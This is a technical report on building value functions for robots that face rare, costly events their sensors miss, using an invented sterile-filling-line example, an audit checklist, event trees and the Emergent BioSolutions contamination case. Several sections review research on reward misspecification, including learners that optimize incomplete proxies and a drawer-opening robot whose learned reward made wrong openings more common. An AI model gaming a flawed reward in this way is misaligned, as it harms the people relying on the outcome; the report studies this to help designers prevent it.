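# Designing value functions for rare events whose costs sensors do not record

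## The problem and a worked example

In machine learning, a value function estimates the total future reward or cost to expect from a situation. A robot that learns by trial and error can use one to compare actions whose effects come later. The estimate can reflect only the costs that went into it, and some costs leave no physical trace. A drug maker, for example, may have to throw away a whole batch because of a touch too light to scratch anything. Such losses are institutional costs, which come from rules, contracts, regulators, courts or lost trust rather than from the physical event itself. The design problem is to build a value function that weights these costs properly, even though sensors do not record them and the events that lead to them almost never happen.

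### The sterile line

A single example will serve throughout. Its numbers are invented.

A robot moves trays in a sterile filling line. It can take a fast path lasting 10 seconds or a careful path lasting 12. Line time costs $1 a second. The robot brushes a sterile barrier once in 10,000 transfers on the fast path and once in 1,000,000 on the careful path. Each brush costs $400,000 in discarded product, investigation and stopped production. Neither the camera nor the force sensor shows the brush. For simplicity, the example assumes that people at the plant always find out later by other means.

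The expected cost of a transfer is the cost of the time plus the chance of a brush multiplied by what a brush costs.

| Path | Line time | Chance of a brush | Expected brush cost | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $10 | 1 in 10,000 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
| Careful | $12 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $12.40 |

If the objective counts only time, the fast path costs $10 and the slower path costs $12, so the fast path scores better. Over 10,000 transfers, choosing it saves $20,000 of line time but adds $396,000 of expected brush losses.

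### The terms, on the line

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (here the robot's controller) learns from the consequences of its actions. Its terms fit the example closely.

The state is the actual situation, including where the tray and the gripper are and whether the gripper has touched the barrier. It also includes the institutional state, which is central to this report and consists of the non-physical facts that determine what a deviation costs, such as whether the plant classes the zone as sterile. A deviation is any departure from the intended physical action, such as a contact, a misplacement, or a delay. The observation is what the robot receives, which here is a camera image and a force reading. Definitions of "state" vary. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, encourage readers to think of the state informally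 as whatever information the agent has about its environment. Murphy (2024), in a more recent overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, separates the hidden state of the world from the partial, noisy observation of it. The sterile line needs Murphy's distinction because the problem arises from the difference between the state and what the robot observes.

A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and a cost is a negative reward. On the line, the reward is −$1 for every second and should be −$400,000 for a brush. An episode is one attempt at the task, here one transfer, and the return is the sum of rewards over one episode. A clean fast transfer has a return of −$10, and one with a brush has a return of −$400,010.

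Many formulations also multiply rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 at every step, so that later rewards count for less. Murphy describes a case with steps of a tenth of a second and a factor of 0.95, which is equivalent to looking about two seconds ahead. With those settings, a $400,000 charge that arrives one minute after the brush is discounted to far less than a cent. The worked example therefore assigns the whole cost to the transfer that caused it and does not discount.

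A policy maps what the agent perceives to what it does. At the start of a transfer, the policy "always take the fast path" has a value of −$50, and "always take the careful path" has a value of −$12.40. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of rewards, so no refinement of the value function can account for a cost that the reward omits.

Values also change during an episode. Halfway along the fast path, the robot has passed the barrier and has five seconds left. The remaining cost is $5 if the gripper did not touch the barrier and $400,005 if it did, because the brush is charged at the end. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a value function that takes only the image as input must give both the same value, and its best estimate is the average, $45. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) works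 through a small, similar case in which a room with a treasure and a room with a tiger both look dark. The value of "dark" is half the value of the treasure room, which is wrong for both rooms.

### Three faults

The obvious way to repair a time-only objective is to add the $400,000 cost to it, and sometimes that is enough. But three separate faults are possible: the cost may be missing from the objective, it may be included but occur too rarely to learn from, or the model's inputs may lack the facts that determine it. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

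In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a designer's preferences form a true reward function, and an agent maximizes a proxy for it. On the sterile line, the true reward counts both time and brushes, but the proxy omits brushes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage", such as two seconds on the sterile line.

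More training does not help, because the fast path is the correct answer to the problem as the designer posed it. Better optimization may even do harm. If the robot could choose among many paths instead of two, an objective that counts only time would reward it for cutting ever closer to the barrier. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) studies the general case, where the reward covers only some of the attributes the user cares about, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing that reward indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low. Marklund and colleagues add that, under their own conditions, random or simple behavior is safe and the danger comes from competence. The claim that such behavior is safe does not carry over to the sterile line, where a clumsy robot would brush the barrier too.

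Some flaws in an objective do not make behavior worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies and scored them by the true reward. In one task, the true reward balanced economic, health and political costs. A proxy that ignored political cost produced misalignment, but one that gave health too little weight did not. This comparison covers only two proxies in one task, but it resembles the present problem because physical measurements do not capture political cost either.

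Including the cost in the objective is not enough either. Suppose the designer adds a $400,000 penalty and triggers it from the force sensor. The sensor does not register the brush, so the penalty is never applied and the robot trains on the same rewards as before. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) formalizes problems in which a reward exists but the agent only sometimes observes it, with a separate process, the monitor, determining whether it is visible. On the line, the monitor would be whatever links the plant's finding back to the transfer that caused it. The brush is an omitted variable, meaning something that affects the true cost but is missing from the objective, the training labels or the model's inputs. In this example, it is missing from the labels even though the objective includes it.

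Suppose that someone labels every brush correctly and the objective charges the full $400,000. The learner can still misjudge the fast path because brushes are so rare. A training run of 1,000 fast transfers has about a 90% chance of containing no brush. The average cost in such a run is $10, which makes the fast path look better than the careful one. The other 10% or so of runs contain at least one brush, and their average cost is $410 or more, over eight times the true figure. No run of this length therefore gives an estimate close to the true $50. Raising the penalty doesn't change the estimate in runs without a brush, because the penalty is never applied in them.

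No algorithm can get around this using the data alone. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) contains a proof that adapts easily to this case. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in which of two actions carries a rare transition of probability p, and the learner gets N samples of each action. With probability (1 − p)^N the transition never appears, and the data then look the same in both worlds. Given those data, the learner's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to one, whatever rule it uses. If Np is at most 1/4, the transition is absent from the data with probability at least 3/4, so in at least one of the worlds the learner errs with probability at least 3/8. For a brush rate of 1 in 10,000, and assuming the safe path never brushes, this bound applies for up to 2,500 trial transfers on each path. The learner therefore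 needs knowledge from another source, such as a simulator or an engineer who knows which path runs near the barrier.

Even a brush that occurs in training may not have a lasting effect. Many learners draw their training examples from a replay buffer, a limited store of recent experience. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reported that large negative rewards do not solve the problem for deep Q-networks, a widely used kind of learner with such a buffer. Once the catastrophic episodes drop out of the buffer, the updated values no longer steer the agent away from the states that led to them, and it returns to those states.

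Testing has the same problem. Running the careful path continuously until it produces one brush would take 139 days on average. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concluded that methods that rely on plain sampling should be expected to fail to provide guarantees for highly reliable systems. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue that safe deployment depends on how often such events might occur, and find that estimating this frequency by plain sampling takes too much computation to be practical.

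The missing input is harder to notice because the objective and the data can both be correct. In the base example, a brush always has the same price. Suppose instead that the plant classes the zone as sterile during only 1 transfer in 100, and that a brush costs nothing at other times. The camera image is the same in both cases. Averaged over all transfers, the fast path now costs $10.40 and the careful path about $12.00, so a model that receives only the image learns to take the fast path every time, even during sterile transfers, when its expected cost is still $50. A model that also received the zone's classification would take the careful path during sterile transfers and the fast path otherwise, for an average of about $10.02. Murphy calls this problem perceptual aliasing, meaning that one image can correspond to several situations, each of which may require a different action.

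Amodei and colleagues earlier sorted accidents along similar lines, by where in the design process things went wrong. They grouped together all the cases in which the objective is correct but the system acts on bad beliefs, whether from poor data or from a model that is not expressive enough. That group is worth splitting here because more brushes in the training data would solve the problem of the cost being rare, but not the problem of the missing input. If the images are identical, even a million labeled brushes still yield one average.

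### Why lopsided stakes are not the difficulty

If the costs, the probabilities and the state are all known, the difference in size between a $400,000 loss and a $2 saving is not the hard part of the example. Murphy describes choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, and that principle does not require gains and losses to be of similar size.

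Suppose that in a classification problem a false alarm costs C_FP and a missed case costs C_FN. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the rule that a classifier should treat a case as real whenever the probability that it is real exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). This threshold is one half when the costs are equal, and changing the costs moves the threshold without changing the rest of the method.

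For each transfer on the sterile line, the choice between the fast and careful paths depends on how likely the fast path is to brush the barrier. We assume for now that the careful path never does. Taking the careful path unnecessarily costs an extra $2, while taking the fast path when it brushes the barrier costs $399,998 more than the careful path would have. The careful path is therefore better whenever the chance of a brush exceeds 2/400,000, or 1 in 200,000. The actual rate is 1 in 10,000, twenty times that threshold, so the careful path is the better choice. If a brush cost ten times as much, the threshold would fall to 1 in 2,000,000, but the calculation would be just as simple.

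Errors in the inputs do more harm when the stakes are lopsided. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening case in which missing a patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. Moving the threshold from one half to one third cuts the expected loss by 17.4%. An overconfident model that turns a true probability of 40% into an estimate of 22.9% loses the entire benefit, because the estimate falls below the new threshold. The robot is vulnerable to the same error. If it estimated the fast path's brush rate at 1 in 250,000, it would take the fast path even with the exact dollar cost of a brush.

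### The order of work

Expected-cost reasoning works once its inputs are right, so most of the effort goes into the inputs. The designer first finds what the learned objective leaves out, then traces the downstream costs and estimates them, using real incidents as a guide. The next step is to give the value function the facts that the sensors miss. These steps should come before choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a risk measure such as CVaR (the average cost over the worst outcomes), and before training and testing on events that almost never happen. Much of the needed information is in written documents, so the next task is to turn those into rewards, constraints and rules, and to check whether models act on the costs they read about. Some costs will still be unknown when the tray is ready to move, and the robot needs a policy for that too. The limits of these methods come last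 because they depend on which inputs the designer managed to get.

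## Finding what the learned objective leaves out

Before any training, a designer can audit an objective by writing out the reward as a formula and listing the things that could happen at the plant without changing its result. Nothing on that list carries a penalty, even if the designer intended one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, call a reward misspecified when at least one of its optimal policies violates something the designer expected. The time-only reward on the sterile line fits this definition, because the designer expects no contact with the barrier and the fast path sometimes touches it.

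Designers cannot rely on memory to complete the list. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may ignore a state, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they wrongly believe it is impossible. A more mechanical method is to invent pairs of episodes that differ in real cost and calculate the return of each. If the returns are equal, the objective omits whatever makes the real costs differ.

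### The reward of a working robot

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained it to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso on a commercial machine, using a reward function that can be written in full in three lines.

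| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Last step of a successful episode | 0 |
| Last step of a failed episode | −C_fail |
| Every other step | −1 |

C_fail is a large constant, chosen so that failed episodes get low values. The formula uses only the number of steps an episode took and whether it succeeded, so anything else can affect the value only through those. Human raters judge each episode on several quality measures, and the researchers combine these judgments into a single success label. For espresso, success means finishing every stage within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds). An episode that runs over time therefore ends with the same −C_fail as one with a dropped portafilter.

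The value function learns from these returns. At each recorded moment, it uses the robot's observations and the instruction to predict the return from there to the end of the episode. In a successful episode, that return is minus the number of steps remaining. The function outputs a probability distribution over 201 bins, and the average of that distribution is the value.

This function grades the training data rather than choosing movements while the robot works. Each action's grade is its advantage, which is the sum of the rewards over the next few steps and the predicted value after them, minus the predicted value before them. Suppose the function predicts 100 remaining steps, the robot takes 10, and the function then predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the action did ten steps better than expected. If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the training example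 carries the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate both good and bad actions with these tags, and at run time the robot receives the positive tag. Corrections by human operators always get the positive tag, on the assumption that experts correct well, so an operator who brushed the barrier during a correction would teach the policy to do the same.

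The method works well on the outcomes it measures. On the espresso task and the hardest laundry task, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. In a smaller experiment more relevant to an audit, Amin and colleagues tightened the success label so that a folded T-shirt counted only if its collar was centered and faced up. They started each episode from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Training can therefore remove a fault that the label counts as a failure, but the label creates no pressure to remove faults it leaves out.

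On the sterile line, a rater watching the video would mark a brushed transfer as a success. Suppose instead that the raters receive the plant's findings and count every brush as a failure. With one-second steps, the careful path has the higher value once C_fail exceeds about 20,200, so a large enough C_fail seems to solve the problem.

Adjusting C_fail stops working once there is a second kind of failure. If the careful path also exceeds its time limit once in 1,000 transfers, at a cost of $50, and the fast path never does, the careful path's expected cost rises from $12.40 to $12.45, still about a quarter of the fast path's $50. But under the π∗0.6 reward, the careful path scores worse because it is slower and fails about ten times as often. No value of C_fail makes it the better choice, and raising C_fail widens the gap, because the same penalty applies to a $50 delay and a $400,000 loss.

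The tags also don't record how far an action falls below the threshold. An action that misses it by one step and an action that misses it by the equivalent of $400,000 both become "Advantage: negative". Severity can affect the tags only by shifting the averages that the value function predicts, and a single C_fail prevents this by giving every failure the same penalty. The reward is still a reasonable choice for laundry, where failed folds are all about equally bad.

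### Robot value functions in 2026

Newer systems describe failures in more detail, though mostly in terms of physical progress. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Learning while Deploying*. They trained a single policy on a fleet of 16 robots, with a reward of 1 for a successful episode and 0 for everything else, so time-outs and breakages again get the same reward. The policy reached an average score of 0.95 across eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. Its value targets use an optimistic quantile of the values of stored actions, partly to keep rare successes from being averaged out, but there is no similar protection for rare disasters.

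*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) supplements the final outcome with a bonus for progress and a penalty for predicted risk of failure. In the paper's example, pushing a misaligned connector toward the socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely, while pulling it back looks like a setback but helps. The penalty grows with the chance of failure but not with how much harm a failure would do, because the labels used to train the risk predictor record only success or failure.

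*RePO-VLA* (2026) argues that labeling every failure zero is too coarse, since a failed attempt may include a good approach and a stable grip. It grades failed episodes by how closely they resemble successful ones. That suits a robot learning to grasp, but a transfer in which the robot brushes against something looks almost exactly like a clean one and would score near the top. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model, comes closer to measuring severity. It separates irreversible failures, such as drops and spills, from attempts that stall by looking for a sharp fall in predicted progress. A brush causes no such fall, and irreversibility does not distinguish a spilled glass of water from a spilled vial of medicine.

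The wider field looks similar. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 methods by what each one estimates: whether the task is done or about to fail, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, what stage, time or return remains, or some combination of these. None of the categories is the cost of a failure. A model that predicts expected return could include that cost if someone first put it into the reward.

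A few systems do account for the consequences of failure. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates whether a robot's alarm is worth acting on, computes an expected cost to completion that includes resets and retries. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) multiplies the probability of a harmful interaction by its severity, though in a motion planner's objective rather than a learned value function. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a failure predictor to account for unequal consequences, and reports that most such predictors in robotics are still evaluated with metrics that ignore those differences. A designer could include a $400,000 batch loss in any of these frameworks, but would have to supply the figure.

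### Costs missing from labels, causes missing from features

Many designers fit a reward to scores instead of writing it by hand. Each recorded transfer has a cost score, and a model learns to predict that score from features such as speed. A cost can be missing from either of two places, and the symptoms depend on which.

If the people who score transfers record only line time, their labels omit the brush. Even if the model has a feature for contact, the scores don't vary with it, so its coefficient comes out as zero. The model's predictions on new transfers match the scores perfectly. Nothing in the learned reward indicates the omission, so no test against the same kind of label can expose it.

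Now suppose that the accountants charge the $400,000 to the right transfer, but the model has no feature for contact. The cost is in the labels while its cause is missing from the features. The fitted model then assigns the cost to whatever features tend to accompany contact. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the linear case takes only a few lines to derive. Let s be 1 for the fast path and 0 for the careful one, let c be 1 if the gripper touches the barrier and 0 if it does not, and let the true cost be

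cost = β0 + β1·s + β2·c + noise,

where the noise has no correlation with s. A least-squares fit on s alone has the slope Cov(s, cost) / Var(s). Substituting the true cost gives

slope = β1 + β2·Cov(s, c) / Var(s) = β1 + β2δ.

Here δ is the slope from a regression of contact on speed, which is the difference in brush rates between the two paths. The coefficient on speed includes the effect of contact in proportion to δ, so it is correct if δ is zero.

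On the sterile line, β1 is −$2 because the fast path saves two seconds. β2 is $400,000, and δ is 1/10,000 − 1/1,000,000, or 0.000099. The fitted coefficient is −$2 + $39.60 = $37.60, which equals the true difference between $50.00 and $12.40. The model therefore makes the right choice on this line, but for an incomplete reason. The error appears when the model is used on a line where the relationship between speed and contact is different.

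| Line | True extra cost of the fast path | Fitted extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | +$37.60 | +$37.60 |
| No barrier | −$2.00 | +$37.60 |
| Barrier beside the careful path, brush rates swapped | −$41.60 | +$37.60 |

Where no barrier exists, the model still applies a $37.60 penalty for speed, so the robot wastes $2 on every transfer avoiding a contact that cannot happen. On the third line, the same coefficient makes the robot take the path with brushing contact, at an expected loss of $41.60 per transfer. More data from the original line would only make the $37.60 estimate more precise.

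The formula is exact for linear least squares. Neural networks have no single coefficient for speed, but they can make the same kind of error. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies rewards fitted to people's choices between pairs of behaviors, including cases where the learner cannot observe a feature that drives the choices. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low error on test data but produces poor behavior when an agent optimizes it. Optimization changes which situations the agent encounters, which in turn changes the correlations that the fit relied on.

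A missing feature leaves evidence in the model's prediction errors. On the original line, the fitted model predicts $50 for each fast transfer, which is $40 too high nearly every time and about $399,960 too low once in 10,000 transfers. An engineer who deletes the rare large errors as outliers deletes the only sign of the problem. A cost missing from the labels does not show up in these errors, so the audit has to compare the labels with a record that someone else keeps, such as the plant's log of discarded batches.

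### When an omission does damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a way to tell which omissions matter. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes share a limited budget, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that counts only J < L of the attributes, and it maximizes that proxy within the budget.

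Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the process would not have settled. On the sterile line, the omitted attribute is clearance from the barrier and the counted one is speed.

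An attribute at its floor may still be acceptable, so Theorem 2 deals with how low utility can fall. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy ends with utility at or below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

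Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The same eventual loss occurs if the proxy counts any other pair of attributes.

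An equal split gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement quality gives each of them about 7.1 and leaves the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, about 30% below the best outcome. The loss is limited because negative values have positive squares and would use up budget too, so pushing the omitted attributes below zero would not help the optimizer.

The cost of a tray transfer is also bounded. With two paths to choose from, the worst policy costs $50 on average. Even a robot that left no clearance and brushed every time would cost just over $400,000 a transfer, so "arbitrarily low" is too strong for one transfer. The model also assumes complete optimization, while methods such as that of Amin and colleagues keep the new policy fairly close to the behavior in the training data. The assumption that attributes compete for a budget fits better, since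 speed and clearance do compete here. The floor is the hardest part to judge, because the transfer ends after 10 or 12 seconds but a customer's trust can keep falling with each incident. A limit on the robot's movements therefore does not limit the institutional cost.

Omitting an event from the objective is harmless when the omission cannot change which action is best. If both paths brushed the barrier equally often, or at rates that differed by less than the earlier threshold of 1 in 200,000, a time-only objective would still rank the paths correctly.

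Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two further safe cases. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does, but it is hard to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them. Small improvements are also safe if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained per unit of budget. A time-only objective on the sterile line doesn't meet that condition, because it includes a gain of $2 and omits a loss of $39.60. Sensitivities change as the robot makes improvements, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the proxy repeatedly.

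### Nine flawed proxies and what came later

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by charging $4 for a brush. A proxy with an ontological error measures the wrong thing, such as contact force instead of contamination. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, for example by counting only costs that arise before the transfer ends.

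| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
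| Covid policy | Political cost ignored | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Smooth movement underweighted | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontology | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces money cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in one of the four misweighted cases and in four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and longer training on the misweighted Atari proxy eventually lowered the true reward. Still, the pattern suggests looking for missing costs before adjusting the weights of those already included.

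In four cases, the harm appeared suddenly as the researchers made the policy network larger. In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, smaller networks let cars merge onto the highway with a slight slowdown. Past a certain size, the networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp. This raised average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but commute times also rose because some cars never got on. The glucose task showed no sudden shift, but it is closer to this report's subject. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the safer treatment cost the patient more overall. The proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so a positive correlation did not rule out these failures.

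More recent work has found damage that does not show up as a fall in performance. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer supplying the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% under Robometer.

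Both usual checks passed, since success went up and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. But most failures were attempts that made no progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success. In the type of training that Luo and colleagues analyze, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Their main experiments compare rewards, not network sizes, so they don't show whether the sudden shifts of 2022 recur in current robots.

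The same rule applies to a brush that the sensors do not record. Suppose an untrained policy completes 30% of transfers and stalls on the rest, and 1 in 10,000 completed transfers includes a brush. The reward model gives brushed and clean transfers the same score. If training raises completion to 90%, every chart the engineers look at improves, but the number of brushes per attempt triples.

### An audit checklist

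1. Write the reward as a formula and list its inputs. For a learned reward, include the instructions that the raters followed.
2. Invent pairs of episodes with different real costs and compute both returns. On the sterile line, start with a clean and a brushed transfer, then compare a time-out with a ruined batch.
3. List every kind of failure that shares a label, with a rough cost beside each. Split the label if a single constant could reverse the choice between two actions.
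4. Write down the states left out because they seemed impossible, and ask someone who works on the line whether they are.
5. For each omitted cost, estimate how much it differs between the available actions, and compare that with what the objective would gain by ignoring it.
6. Look for costs counted twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of penalizing both collisions and the repair bill, which charges for the same damage to the car twice.
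7. Compare the labels with records kept outside the training data, such as batch-disposal logs and customer complaints.
8. Refit a learned reward on data from another site, where speed and contact go together differently. A coefficient that changes a lot may be absorbing the effect of a missing feature.
9. Before training, score episodes from the initial policy and sort them by what really happened. Any harmful outcome that scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace is likely to become more common.
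10. Record how the designer arrived at the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* treats an unexplained reward as a probable product of trial and error, and a warning sign.
11. Repeat the audit when the policy gets larger, gains new movements or moves to another line.

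## Tracing and pricing the downstream costs

Once an audit has found that the objective omits the brush, the designer needs to assign the brush a cost. The worked example has so far used $400,000 without deriving it. At a real plant, the designer has to calculate the cost from what happens after the contact, and that cost varies from one brush to the next.

### From contact to cost

An event tree starts from one deviation and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a cost and a probability, and the probability depends on everything that came before. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path's ending, and adding the costs gives its total cost. The expected cost of the deviation is the sum of probability times total cost over all the endings.

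On the sterile line, staff always discover a brush eventually, so the detection branch splits on when they do. In 80% of cases, they discover it before the batch leaves the plant. They then discard the batch three times out of four and otherwise keep it after an assessment. In the other 20%, the batch has already left and they recall it. Every brush leads to an investigation, which costs $50,000 including the idle line. Discarding a batch costs $200,000 and recalling one costs $350,000. The regulator also orders a longer production stop, which costs $1 million, after 10% of discards and 50% of recalls.

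| Found | Batch | Regulator | Chance | Bill | Chance × bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Kept | No action | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Before release | Discarded | Accepts the report | 54% | $250,000 | $135,000 |
| Before release | Discarded | Orders a stop | 6% | $1,250,000 | $75,000 |
| After release | Recalled | Accepts the report | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| After release | Recalled | Orders a stop | 10% | $1,400,000 | $140,000 |
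| All endings | | | 100% | | $400,000 |

The most common ending costs $250,000, so a designer who priced the typical incident would get a figure well below the total. The two endings with an ordered stop make up 16% of cases and contribute $215,000 of the total, but a plant has the fewest records of them. A designer who assumed that regulators stop production after 10% of recalls, as they do after discards, would estimate the total at $320,000.

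### Why multiplied scores can mislead

Someone has to identify the branches first, and many plants already have a list of failures to start from. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through a process step by step and writes down how each step could fail and what would follow. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the existing checks would probably miss the failure. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

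Suppose a team compares a brush on the fast path with a misplaced tray, which happens once in 50 transfers and costs $20 to correct.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Expected cost per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | 9 | 2 | 10 | 180 | $40.00 |
| Misplaced tray | 4 | 8 | 6 | 192 | $0.40 |

The misplaced tray ranks first, although the brush costs a hundred times as much on average. The scores are ordinal, so they put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are. Each brush failure costs 20,000 times as much as a misplaced tray, but its severity score is only 2.25 times as high. Trays are misplaced 200 times as often, but their occurrence score is only 4 times as high. Multiplying the scores therefore underrates rare, severe failures the most. If each point stood for a factor of ten, it would be correct to add the scores. The list of failures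 is still useful for finding branches, but the ranking should come from probabilities and costs.

### The break-even price

The designer may not need an exact figure. If a brush costs C dollars, a fast transfer costs 10 + 0.0001C on average and a careful one 12 + 0.000001C. The two are equal when

C = 2 / (0.0001 − 0.000001) = 2 / 0.000099 ≈ $20,200.

This is the break-even price, above which the careful path is better. The estimate of $400,000 is nearly 20 times as high, so the careful path would still be right if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate. Even the cheapest ending in the tree, at $50,000, is above the break-even price, so changing the branch probabilities cannot change the choice. A plant with only these two paths could stop refining the tree.

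The price of a brush sometimes needs to be precise. Suppose a third path takes 13 seconds and brushes the barrier once in 10 million transfers. Compared with the careful path, it costs $1 more and prevents 0.0000009 brushes per transfer, so its break-even price is about $1.1 million per brush. At $400,000 a brush it isn't worth taking, but it would be if that price were too low by a factor of three. A designer who limits the brush rate instead of pricing brushes still sets a price implicitly, which is the constraint's shadow price.

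### The decision threshold

The robot may also be unsure whether a brush would cost anything. Suppose again that brushes are costly only in a sterile zone, and let p be the probability that the zone is sterile. Taking the careful path in an ordinary zone is a false alarm and wastes c_FP = $2. Taking the fast path in a sterile zone is a missed case and costs, on average, c_FN = $37.60 more than the careful path. Each figure is a regret, the extra cost compared with the better choice.

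The careful path has an expected regret of (1 − p)·c_FP, and the fast path has one of p·c_FN. The careful path is better when

p·c_FN > (1 − p)·c_FP,

which rearranges to Elkan's rule:

p > p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 2 / 39.60 ≈ 5%.

The robot should take the careful path whenever the chance that the zone is sterile exceeds about 5%. This threshold is equivalent to the break-even price of $20,200, which is 5.05% of $400,000. It applies to the chance that a brush would matter, while the earlier threshold of 1 in 200,000 applied to the chance that a brush would happen. A designer who confused the two and entered $400,000 as c_FN would send the robot down the careful path in zones that are almost certainly ordinary. The same formula can be used to judge whether a language model acts on costs it has read.

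### Emergent BioSolutions, 2021

Real incidents show which branches an invented tree is missing. In 2020 the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions agreed to make Covid-19 vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at one plant in Baltimore. On March 5, 2021, Johnson & Johnson found an abnormal test result in one batch, and later tests traced it to contamination with AstraZeneca's vaccine (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions*).

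In April, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, reviewed the plant's security footage. Their report, which the House Select Subcommittee published, describes unsealed bags of medical waste touching walls and containers of raw material. It also describes an operator who entered both vaccines' production areas on one day with no record of a shower in between. The inspectors did not show that any of these contacts caused the contamination, but they wrote that there was "no assurance" that other batches were free of it. The sterile line's tree has no branch for this outcome, in which one bad batch can put nearby batches under suspicion.

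The contaminated batch seems to have hurt no one. Emergent (2021) told the FDA that the batch never left its control and that tests found no contamination in the other batches. The harm to people came from losing vaccine supply during a pandemic. About 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired in quarantine, according to the House Select Subcommittee, so the quarantine itself made them unusable.

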